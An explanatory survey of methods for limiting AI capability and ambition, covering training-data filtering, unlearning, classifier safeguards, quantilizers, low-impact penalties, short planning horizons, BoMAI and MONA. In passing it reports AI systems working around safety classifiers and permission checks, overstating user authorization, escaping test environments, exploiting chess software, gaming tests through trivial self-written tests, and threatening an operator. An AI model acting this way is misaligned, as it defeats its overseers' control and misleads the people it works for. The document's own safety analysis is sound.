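The engineer K. Eric Drexler doubts that subjects have sharp boundaries. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the example of a system that translates chemistry textbooks, which will do better if it can draw on mathematics. A system that translates histories of chemistry will do better with both chemistry and general history. Drexler expects developers to divide knowledge among the parts of a system without strict boundaries, in whatever way makes the system work best, and not to restrict any part.

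In practice, researchers define a domain by a collection of documents and a set of questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) supplies both for knowledge related to weapons. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) contains about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The biology questions cover relatively harmless facts that are closely related to dangerous ones, so researchers can publish the test without publishing instructions for a weapon.

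A high score doesn't necessarily show knowledge of the domain. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives.

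Deciding which documents belong to a domain raises a similar problem. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove material on biological threats from a model's training text. A keyword list alone removed 9.4% of the documents in the last stage of training. When a second program reviewed the flagged documents and removed only those with more than about a 1% chance of belonging to the domain, the share fell to 5.0%. Raising that cutoff to 50% reduced it to 2.0%. The largest of these three versions of the domain is more than four times the size of the smallest, and nothing in biology determines which is correct.

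### Absent, removed and withheld knowledge

Developers have three main ways to keep a model from using knowledge of a subject. They can filter the subject out of the training data, so the model never learns it. They can train a finished model to lose the knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Or they can leave the knowledge in place and stop the model from sharing it, either by training it to refuse certain requests or by running a separate program, called a classifier, that blocks them.

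Refusals and classifiers limit what a system does for a user, which may be enough to prevent misuse. But the minimality principle also covers what the system might plan by itself, and a system that declines to discuss virology can still use its knowledge of virology when it plans. Data filtering and successful unlearning limit what the system can think about.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, as two configurations of one model with identical weights, the numbers that training sets inside a network. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available directly only to people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background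 make a known chemical or biological weapon. The safeguards on Fable 5.1 don't remove any of that ability, because the two configurations share the same weights.

Withholding is easy to adjust because changing the policy doesn't require a new model. For example, Anthropic set Fable 5.1's safeguards to allow all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, though they are otherwise meant to block the same risky exchanges as those of its predecessor, Fable 5. But the limit also depends on the system not working around the safeguards. In fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks while trying to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized.

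When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed requests on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Using a less capable model for these answers is close to what Yudkowsky proposed, but it happens only when a classifier recognizes the request, and Fable 5 keeps its full knowledge for everything else.

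Even when knowledge is withheld, someone has to decide what the domain includes. Anthropic drew the boundary widely to avoid missing anything. The safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the requests they caught were harmless. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi said the range of biology questions sent to the weaker model was sometimes comically broad.

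### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training several language models from scratch, varying only the training text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). To build the filters, the researchers used another language model to pick technical terms from thousands of papers on biological threats. The simplest filter discarded any document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the text in the main stage of training. A more selective filter ran the flagged documents through a classifier and discarded only those labeled relevant. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

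The table gives the results for the unfiltered model and two filtered ones. The general knowledge score is the average of four unrelated or mostly unrelated tests.

| Filter | Biological threats, multiple choice | Biological threats, each answer rated separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, then keywords and classifier in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

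The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test and lost almost nothing in general knowledge. They still scored well above chance on the multiple-choice version, perhaps because shortcuts still let them rule out answers. The unfiltered model's scores were also modest, since the researchers stopped at a model that got half of the original biology questions right. The experiment shows that filtering can keep knowledge out of a weak model, but not how well it works on a very strong one.

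More importantly, the knowledge was hard to put back. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, making 10,000 small adjustments to their weights. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't affect the filtered models' scores for biological threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the leading methods applied after training, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material.

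Still, the retraining used 300 million tokens, less than a tenth of a percent of the original training text, and took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think the main obstacle would be finding good text to train on, since the WMDP data and questions cost over $200,000 to make. This obstacle would slow down a small group of criminals, but probably not a government or an AI company that later decided its model needed to know the subject.

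Filtering seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that answering a question about virology requires precise information found in only a few documents, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests can arise from almost any text. If so, designers could use filtering to keep a model from learning a science, but probably not from developing a disposition to deceive people.

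More recent work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which reduced medical ability just as much while harming other abilities less. With this filter, their largest models needed about 7,000 times as much training compute to reach a given level of medical ability.

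Expressing the limit as a slowdown lets engineers compare filters on a given subject with a single number. It also lets them estimate how long the limit might last. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and the same improvements help filtered models equally, a 7,000-fold slowdown would last about five years.

Companies have published little about how far they use filtering for this purpose. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned removing harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how well this had worked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material, and leaves filters for individual harms to future training.

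### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning takes less computation than training a new model without the subject. Li and colleagues proposed a method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) along with their benchmark, WMDP. RMU trains the model on dangerous text to push the network's internal activity towards a random pattern, so that later layers receive no useful information. It also trains the model on harmless text, penalizing any change in the activity there. Researchers count the unlearning as successful if the model's WMDP score falls while its score on a general test stays about the same.

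A low score may mean only that the model can no longer retrieve the knowledge in the usual way. Retraining gives a stricter test. If a model recovers facts that the retraining text doesn't contain, it must still have had them in some form. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on a small portion of the set, and tested them on the rest. The models recovered much of it. Most of them recovered some of the removed knowledge even after retraining on harmless material.

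*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested three unlearning methods, including RMU and a new one called K-FADE, on a model with seven billion parameters. After 200 steps of retraining on Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers or a small sample of the dangerous papers, the model regained nearly all of its performance on the WMDP biology questions. K-FADE was the most resistant to retraining on Wikipedia text but failed against related papers. A company that keeps control of its model could repeat the unlearning after each round of training, but this helps little once other people have the weights.

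In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), retraining a model on a few biology samples also restored its knowledge of cybersecurity. This would be very surprising if the method had erased two separate bodies of facts, but less so if it had blocked access to both in the same way. Retraining on unrelated samples didn't restore the knowledge in these experiments, so researchers disagree about how little retraining is enough.

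Some evidence that forgotten knowledge can be recovered is weaker than it looks. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that retraining eventually restores the knowledge, whichever method was used to remove it. After ten passes through the retraining data, recovery reached 0.999 for RMU and 0.752 for the most resistant method, on a measure with a maximum of 1. But that data included the forgotten examples, and a model that had never seen them would also learn some of them in ten passes. Retraining on indirect substitutes recovered far less.

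Looking inside the network avoids this ambiguity. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a small test in which researchers edited a model so that it no longer produced a memorized secret. In the fastest case, a single training step on the secret brought it back, and a probe could still detect the secret perfectly in the edited model. To check whether a system lacks knowledge of a subject, an engineer should therefore quiz it, try to teach it the subject, and look for traces of the subject inside it. Even if the system passes all three tests, a method the engineer didn't try might still reveal the knowledge.

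### How a system can fill the gap

Even if filtering removes every document about a subject from a system's training data, the system may still be able to work the subject out from other things it knows. A system that understands mechanics and steel but has never read about bridges can probably calculate how thick a girder must be, though it can't derive historical facts, such as which bridge fell down in 1879.

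Drexler relies on this second kind of fact when he argues that missing information makes a firm limit. Inference can extend what a system knows, but he is surely right that nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. However, a system that lacks knowledge of a dangerous subject will usually know the neighboring subjects, because they are useful. Some of the WMDP questions are about the findings of particular experiments, so a filtered model may fail the test and still be able to work out the subject's principles. The small models in O'Brien and colleagues' study didn't reason well enough to show how much this matters.

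Knowledge of people is especially hard to leave out. Drexler quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "Almost everything ever written down is about people doing things". Russell meant this as good news, since an AI could learn from that text what people approve of. But a designer who wants a behaviorist genie would have to remove novels, letters, court records and newspapers as well as psychology textbooks. The remaining text might be equations and measurements, and a system that learned only from those would have trouble understanding an order in English.

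A system can also look things up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions with a language model's help, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models did badly without the summary but, like the unfiltered model, did well when it was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the summaries, so combining it with filtering helped, but no defense withstood retraining and the summaries together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, also warns that a model can acquire a missing capability through online search.

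O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who gives a model a search tool could use the tool directly, so the model may add little to what that person can do. This somewhat reduces the concern about misuse, but it does little to reduce the concern about a system acting on its own, which can search without a person. Designers could cut the system off from the internet, but they would then be relying on containment, which can fail. In a test by one of Anthropic's outside partners, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its restricted environment and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

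Developers could also put the same result to good use by training a model without data on a dangerous subject and keeping the missing facts in a separate database that only trusted users can open. Operators could then grant access for a single task and withdraw it afterwards, much as Yudkowsky wanted them to approve each search across subject areas.

If no document contains the answer, a capable system may be able to find it by experiment. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that methods for choosing actions work equally well for choosing what data to collect, which experiments to run and when to consult an outside source. Systems that choose these things learn more from less data, so developers have a reason to build them. The better a system is at making these choices, the less its initial ignorance predicts what it will know a month later.

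Drexler proposes separating learning from doing. Engineers can give a system a fixed memory, so that each new task begins from the same state. This prevents the system from accumulating knowledge over many tasks that it was meant to lack, and it is one of the few controls here that doesn't depend on guessing what the system can infer. Within a single long task, though, the system can still read, experiment and use the results.

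### Narrow tools that are still dangerous

Even a perfect limit on the number of subjects wouldn't ensure safety, because knowledge of one subject can be enough to cause harm. The standard example is biological design tools, AI models that learn from the sequences of proteins, DNA or RNA and propose new sequences with properties that a user wants. Such a tool has no plans for the world and may have no knowledge of people, money or computers. But a user might ask it for a more harmful virus instead of, say, an enzyme that breaks down plastic.

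Anthropic's own testing reflects this concern. Its tests of whether Mythos 5.1 could help create new biological weapons included designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered versions of a virus's shell would still package genetic material. Gene therapists use this virus, called AAV, to carry genes into cells. Both skills belong to a small part of molecular biology and have obvious medical uses. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to create a new weapon.

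Anyone with a design tool would still have to make the sequence in a laboratory, test it and avoid getting caught. The danger therefore depends on what the user already knows, which measuring the tool doesn't capture. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that people can misuse even a safe AI that operators have confined. The user could also be another AI. A general assistant that knows little biology but can operate the tool may be more dangerous than either system alone, and a limit on each system's knowledge wouldn't account for that.

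Counting subjects would thus rank a biological design tool as safer than a chatbot that discusses gardening, cinema and tax law. Designers could instead limit what the tool knows within biology by leaving dangerous viruses out of its training data. Because harmless viruses have dangerous relatives, they would then face the same questions on a smaller scale about where to draw the boundary and what the tool could infer from the remaining data.

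### Dividing the work among bounded services

In his larger proposal, comprehensive AI services, Drexler accepts that ambitious work requires knowledge of many subjects but denies that one system has to know them all. Developers would build many systems that each perform a limited task, and others that develop new services when people need them, rather than a single general mind. Together, these systems could do anything a superintelligent machine could do.

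His main evidence is that people already work this way. No one can run a chemical company alone, but a company can employ specialists in organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations. The specialists learn separately, because most of what a chemist knows doesn't depend on finance. Managers coordinate them while knowing only a little of each field. He adds that AI systems can divide labor without anyone assigning the roles. In one translation system, a managing component chose among thousands of small networks, which came to specialize in different aspects of language during training.

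This division would give designers several places to apply a limit. A part can't pass on information it doesn't have, however the parts communicate. Competition to save computing power should also discourage each part from developing abilities its job doesn't require. And operators could watch which services a task calls on. If a system that organizes food production called on a service for help with making nerve poisons, operators would have a good reason to stop it.

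The usual reply is that hard tasks draw on many subjects at once, so the work can't be divided so neatly. Generations of managers at chemical companies have worked out which questions belong to the chemists and which to the accountants, but nobody has done this for a pivotal act. If the task is to stop every dangerous AI project, a legal plan may fail because of a detail of chip manufacturing, and a technical plan may fail because of how a particular government would react. To notice this, some part of the system has to understand both sides, and that part begins to look like the general mind the proposal was supposed to avoid.

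The Manhattan Project offers some support to both positions. Most of its workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb, so people can divide even a novel and extremely difficult task among workers who know very little about it. But the scientists and officers in charge had to understand how the pieces of work fitted together. The workers' ignorance also did not make the bomb less destructive.

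Drexler concedes part of the objection. Good translation requires knowledge of sport, science, history and human motives, so he doesn't think limits on knowledge suit every task. Instead, he proposes training the system hard for one task. A translation program may know a great deal about the world, but it only turns one text into another. He also thinks broad knowledge can make a system safer by helping it predict what people would object to. For example, a system that knows nothing about people can't manipulate them, but it also can't predict that they would object to having their river poisoned.

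It isn't clear that systems stay limited to their tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that AIs behave more like agents as developers train them on harder problems. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This is evidence about general models trained to solve problems, and Drexler could answer that he wouldn't build the services that way. But developers have mostly chosen to build general models. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share a single set of weights that writes software, does mathematics and designs proteins.

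A restricted system may also lead to an unrestricted one. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a forum comment, considers an AI that is powerful enough for a pivotal act but "blind-to-the-world", and suggests that someone could train the same kind of AI on real-world data and get a general agent. The restriction would then limit only that one system, because the method used to build it would work for any subject. The builders could keep the method secret, but this would only help until somebody else discovered it.

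## How mild optimization differs from domain restriction

Domain restriction limits which options a system has, while mild optimization limits how high a score it pursues among them. A system that knows only chemistry can still push extremely hard for a high score within chemistry. Yudkowsky treats the two as separate principles in the list that *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces. One entry forbids any part of the system from looking for the best solution when an adequate one will do. Another, called "domaining", keeps most searches inside a single subject, so a system working out how to build a molecular machine doesn't also draw on what it knows about its operators.

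Suppose a system has a set of possible actions A and gives each action a a score U(a). A maximizer picks the action in A with the highest score. Domain restriction shrinks A and leaves the rest of the rule alone. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes a rule of this shape, with constraints such as privacy and legality in place of subject areas:

A′ = {a in A : a satisfies every active constraint}

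a* = the action in A′ with the highest U(a)

A quantilizer keeps A as it is and changes how the system picks from it, drawing at random from the top fraction q.

The choice of baseline can also combine the two limits. If the baseline gives zero probability to everything outside chemistry, the quantilizer never leaves chemistry, whatever the value of q. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer confined to chemistry.

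### Four combinations

A chess engine optimizes intensely within a narrow domain. It looks for the strongest move, but only among legal moves, so it can't win by distracting its opponent. The reasoning models that exploited flaws in chess software to register a win had the same goal but a wider set of options.

An AI that filled galaxies with pink cars would be intense and broad, since it would use any means from any subject to raise its score. A thermostat is mild and narrow, since it lets a room stay half a degree too cold and can only switch the heating on or off. A good office assistant is mild and broad. Asked to arrange a trip, the assistant might consult a timetable, phone a hotel or ask a colleague, and then book the first suitable train without checking every route for a cheaper one.

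Intense optimization in a narrow domain is attractive because it seems to offer great ability at low risk. *bounded ai might be viable*, a 2025 forum post from the research organization Convergence Analysis, gives the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold may remove some bottlenecks in biology and, according to the post, is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

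Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* takes the idea further, hypothesizing that people can safely build very powerful optimizers if each one steers only some features of the world, however hard it steers them. Dovetail compares this to electricity, which could do great damage outside its wires but which engineers understand well enough to keep inside them. Engineers can work out the voltage at which insulation fails, but nobody has a comparable figure for optimization.

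Optimization may also undermine domain restriction. Maier and colleagues argue that restrictions on a system's autonomy rule out some high-scoring courses of action, so strong optimization favors resisting the restrictions. A chess engine can't do this because it can represent only chess, but a general system whose designers have told it to stay within chemistry may be able to find plans that get around the rule.

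### A library of 10,000 plans

In an invented example of how the two limits interact, a library holds 10,000 plans, 1,000 in each of ten domains. A proxy score ranks them, and the top three, including one chemistry plan, are harmful. The quantilizer's baseline makes every plan in the permitted set equally likely.

| Rule | Plans it may pick | Harmful plans among them | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
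| Maximizer, whole library | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Maximizer, chemistry only | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| q = 1%, whole library | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| q = 1%, chemistry only | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| q = 10%, whole library | 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% |
| q = 10%, chemistry only | 100 | 1 | 1% |

Confining the maximizer to chemistry achieves nothing, because the best-scoring chemistry plan is harmful too. Confining the quantilizer with q = 1% makes matters worse, raising the chance of harm from 3% to 10%. If m of the N available plans are harmful and all of them are at the top of the ranking, the chance of picking one is

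m ÷ (qN) = (m/N) × (1/q),

provided that the quantilizer chooses among at least m plans. Domain restriction changes only m/N, the share of available plans that are harmful. In the whole library that share is 3 in 10,000, but in chemistry it is 1 in 1,000, more than three times as high.

Suppose the other two harmful plans belong to two different domains, leaving seven domains with none. A designer who confined the quantilizer to a domain chosen at random, with q = 1%, would face a 10% risk in three domains and no risk in the other seven. The average is 3%, the same as the risk for the whole library. So at that value of q, the restriction helps only if the designer has some idea which domains are safe.

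Domain restriction compares better if the number of plans stays the same. A quantilizer with q = 1% over the whole library and one with q = 10% within chemistry both choose among 100 plans, but the chemistry quantilizer has the lower risk, 1% instead of 3%. Its risk is lower partly because it chooses among weaker plans. If chemistry plans are about as good as those in other domains, its 100 come from the top tenth of plans, while the other quantilizer's come from the top hundredth.

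If no plan within chemistry were harmful, a maximizer confined to chemistry would be safe, and making it milder would only worsen its results. The protection from the two limits therefore isn't additive. Adding a restriction to a mild system can eliminate the risk or more than triple it, depending on what the permitted domain contains.

### What each limit guards against

Mild optimization guards against a flawed score. MIRI gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Restricting this AI to buying and selling shares wouldn't help much, since trades alone might cause a crash. A quantilizer based on ordinary traders would be much less likely to cause one, provided that ordinary traders very rarely do.

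Domain restriction guards against methods the designers didn't foresee. Suppose 5% of what factory managers do to cut costs involves bribing an inspector, and bribery always scores in the top tenth. A quantilizer with q = 10% that imitated the managers would choose bribery half the time. A system confined to engineering would never choose it, even if its designers hadn't thought of bribery. This protection requires listing what the system may do rather than what it may not, so Yudkowsky's principles call for "ruling things in".

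The two limits also require a designer to know different things. For a quantilizer, the designer only needs a baseline whose total expected harm is low, even if some of the actions in it are dangerous. For a maximizer confined to a domain, every plan that might score highest has to be safe, because the maximizer will choose a harmful plan if that plan has the highest score.

Few domains are simple enough for anyone to know this. *Rich domain*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, calls a domain rich if people can't search it for all the best strategies and can't easily use its known rules to prove that some event is impossible. The entry places abstract tic-tac-toe at the simple end of its scale but ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than even abstract chess and go, presumably because a real player can also nudge the table or threaten the opponent. Chemistry in a real laboratory must be far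 richer than that, so a designer who puts it on a list of safe domains is guessing.

The post *bounded ai might be viable* accepts that designers must understand a domain well before building a bounded system for it. It therefore excludes poorly understood fields where mistakes could be very damaging, such as automated research on AI alignment, although it would allow subtasks that people can check. It also calls some domains, such as medical research, high-risk because the abilities that do good there are hard to separate from those that do harm.

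### Low impact and bounded tasks

A mild system that stays in its domain may still change far more of the world than its task requires. A low-impact system would try to avoid all large side effects, good or bad. According to *low impact*, another Alignment Forum entry, the hope is that "large" will turn out to be a much simpler idea than "bad", which depends on everything people care about. Designers also wouldn't have to list every harm, where they might miss one that the system became able to cause only later.

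The entry considers comparing the results of a plan with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. The AI would then maximize

task score − λ × expected distance from the do-nothing outcome,

where λ determines how much the penalty counts. The difficult part is defining the distance. If it is the number of things an action affects, every action affects practically everything, since even a switching transistor moves electrons that pull very slightly on distant matter. All plans then get the same penalty, and subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change which plan wins.

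Weather causes a similar problem. Because tiny disturbances grow, almost anything an AI does may rearrange the world's weather a year later. If that already brings the penalty to its maximum, deliberately causing a hurricane adds nothing to it. An AI that didn't yet understand this would behave well in testing and might stop once it understood.

The penalty also applies to the intended effects of a task, which creates another problem. An AI that cured cancer with as little impact as possible might kill enough people to keep the death rate unchanged. Designers could exempt everything that follows from completing the task, but this would also exempt pink paint made of self-replicating machines that kept spreading after the cars were painted. A pivotal act makes the problem worse, since saving the world has an enormous impact by almost any measure. A low-impact AI might therefore carry out the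 act in a way that makes it less likely to work.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubts that low impact is an easier problem than learning what people object to. In comments on Arbital, he prefers having people reject plans with huge side effects and letting the system learn from their decisions. Yudkowsky replied in another Arbital discussion that a system might safely make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. He thought this was plausibly much easier, though still not easy. Operators could use even an incomplete measure of impact to identify which large effects of a plan they should examine before approving it.

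A bounded task limits what the system has to achieve, such as filling one cauldron by 1 p.m. The limit has to apply to the system's parts as well as to the whole. Arbital points out that a system with a bounded task might still contain a process that tries to maximize memory efficiency. Under Yudkowsky's list, each process would stop when it finds an adequate strategy or after, say, five minutes, whichever comes first.

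Yudkowsky wants low impact and bounded tasks together with mildness because each is unreliable alone. A low-impact system that optimizes hard will try to reduce its impact to zero, and a small flaw in the impact measure may then lead it to a bizarre plan, such as freezing the universe. A system with a bounded task may put enormous effort into making success slightly more certain. A mild system with neither of the other properties may find an easy plan that happens to fill galaxies with pink cars. Arbital suggests that a system with all three is much more likely to paint one car, keep its side effects fairly low, and stop.

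### Several minimal designs

With several limits, there may again be no single least dangerous design. A design is minimal if every other design that can do the task and is lower on one quantity is higher on another, and many designs can meet this condition.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) describes an agent by its failure rate compared with a perfect agent and the greatest goal depth for which that rate holds. This depth is roughly how many sub-goals the agent can handle together. An agent that rarely fails at shallow goals and one that often fails at deep goals are both limited, but neither is simply weaker than the other.

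The problem grows with the number of quantities. If the quantities are unrelated and each design is equally likely to be lower on any of them, one design will be lower on both of two quantities half the time. With four quantities, such as strength of optimization, breadth, impact and task size, one design will be lower on all of them only one time in eight. In the remaining cases, someone has to judge which design is more dangerous. Eckersley traces several impossibility theorems in ethics to a similar source, objectives that can't be reduced to one another, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. Those theorems concern what is good for people, so they don't prove that choosing between AI designs is impossible, but they are a reason to doubt that a neutral formula will settle the choice.

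Suppose a task needs any plan from the library's top 1,000, and chemistry suits the task badly, so only ten of its plans rank that high. A company has one system that searches the whole library and another confined to chemistry. The general system is certain to find an adequate plan with q = 10%, while the chemistry system needs q = 1% to be equally certain. A milder setting would make either system less reliable. The general system is milder and the chemistry system is narrower, so both are minimal.

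The general system has a 0.3% chance of harm whether or not chemistry contains a harmful plan, assuming that the library as a whole holds three harmful plans either way. The chemistry system has a 10% chance of harm if chemistry contains a harmful plan and no chance if it doesn't. For a company that is unsure, the chemistry system's chance of harm is therefore 10% multiplied by the probability that chemistry contains a harmful plan. This is lower than 0.3% only if the company is more than 97% sure that chemistry contains none.

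## Planning horizon: limiting how far ahead a system looks

A company that is less than 97% sure about chemistry could limit the system's planning horizon, meaning how far ahead it considers the consequences of its choices, instead of limiting its subjects. For example, an AI asked to cut a factory's electricity bill might turn down a furnace if it considers only this afternoon's bill, but if it considers the next thirty years of bills, it has some reason to care who runs the power company.

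Gathering power usually requires some sacrifice now and brings benefits later. A system that ignores what happens later should therefore have less reason to gather power, even if it is capable of succeeding. This makes the planning horizon unusual among the candidates, because shortening it changes a system's motives and may leave its abilities untouched.

### Discount factors and episodes

In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, engineers usually set the horizon with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now. If a system can earn at most 1 per step, the most it can ever earn is

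1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is 100 when γ = 0.99. A factor of 0.99 therefore gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps. The word "horizon" suggests a firmer boundary than there is. A reward 100 steps away still counts 37% as much as one now, and 37% of the possible total comes from even later steps.

Engineers can also divide a system's work into episodes and have it count only the rewards in the current one, so it gives no weight to anything that happens after the episode ends.

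Suppose a system earns 1 unit of reward per step by doing its job. It could instead earn nothing for 50 steps while it takes control of the factory, and then earn 2 units per step from then on. With γ = 0.99, the job is worth 100 units and the takeover about 121, so the system takes over. With γ = 0.9, the job is worth 10 and the takeover about 0.1. The takeover is worth less than the job once the effective horizon drops below about 73 steps, but that threshold depends on the size of the later reward. If control of the factory brought 1,000 units per step, the horizon would have to drop below about 8. If the episode ends within 50 steps, the system has no such motive to take over, however large the later reward. Most formal work on power-seeking uses discounting, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists that assumption among its limitations.

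Tětek and colleagues note that exponential discounting is the only kind of discounting that treats all times alike and keeps an agent's preferences consistent. This gives it an advantage over a cutoff that moves along with the system. A system that always looks exactly 100 steps ahead ignores step 150 today, but in 50 steps it will take that step into account and may then sacrifice rewards that it values today. Today's system would prefer a successor that ignored everything after step 100, so it lacks reflective stability.

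Shortening an agent's horizon through heavier discounting could make it deteriorate sooner if the agent is mild, meaning it settles for slightly less than the best, and can modify itself. For such an agent, the worst-case loss that Tětek and colleagues calculated grows tenfold every 22 steps with γ = 0.9, but only every 229 steps with γ = 0.99.

### A short-sighted agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that would be generally intelligent but have no reason to seek power in the outside world. Its designers call it Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), where "myopic" means short-sighted.

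BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize reward in the current episode only. Anything it causes outside the room happens after it has collected that reward, so taking over the world would not increase its reward, even if it were capable of doing so.

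This argument assumes that BoMAI has an accurate model of how its rewards are produced, but BoMAI has to learn that model and could learn a false one. A false model might treat the reward as whatever number the computer has stored, and predict that BoMAI could trick the operator into having somebody change that number later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model fits past experience as well as the true one does.

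Cohen and colleagues therefore bias BoMAI against explanations that need a lot of memory during an episode. An explanation that needs ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. An explanation in which outside events affect the current reward must represent the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory than representing one room.

The proofs rest on two assumptions. The first is that the candidates BoMAI considers include both the true explanation and the true strategy of a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes while it learns. The second is that any dangerous explanation that is accurate enough needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one.

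Cohen and colleagues use the assumption about the truth to prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and that the probability of calling on the mentor falls to zero. They add the assumption about memory to prove that the probability of BoMAI using only harmless explanations from some episode onwards approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

The safety theorem doesn't say how many episodes this takes. For the period before that, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* offers only an informal argument. Well before BoMAI knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, it should learn that opening the door ends its rewards. A follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), relies on the same argument. This is a serious gap if, as Yudkowsky argues, builders may not survive an error on the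 first critical try.

The assumption about the truth also makes BoMAI impossible to build, because it would have to simulate the whole world along with a huge number of alternatives. The evidence for the assumption about memory is modest. Among successful programs on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory.

BoMAI could also cause trouble inside the room, because it earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. It might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to withdraw the threat afterwards, since its reward doesn't depend on what happens outside. Cohen and colleagues don't think this is extremely dangerous, because BoMAI can affect the world only through the operator, who could leave and do nothing.

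BoMAI's design does little to limit its thinking, and Cohen and colleagues expect it to far outperform people. If they are right, a system with a short planning horizon can still do an enormous amount of cognition, and a designer who minimized only the horizon could still build an extremely powerful system.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Most jobs can't be done in a sealed room, and many require preparation that pays off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a way for a short-sighted agent to prepare, which they call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

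Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the immediate reward and the other terms are later rewards. MONA replaces all the later rewards with one number:

r₀ + A₀.

A₀ is the approval of an overseer, a person or program that estimates how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer judges the action without seeing its outcome, so the agent gets credit for a preparatory step only if the overseer can tell what the step is for.

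MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in an unwanted way that requires at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three environments. In two, they trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks, using the same feedback at each step for ordinary training and for MONA.

In the programming task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote a program to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but far too simple tests, then poor programs that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

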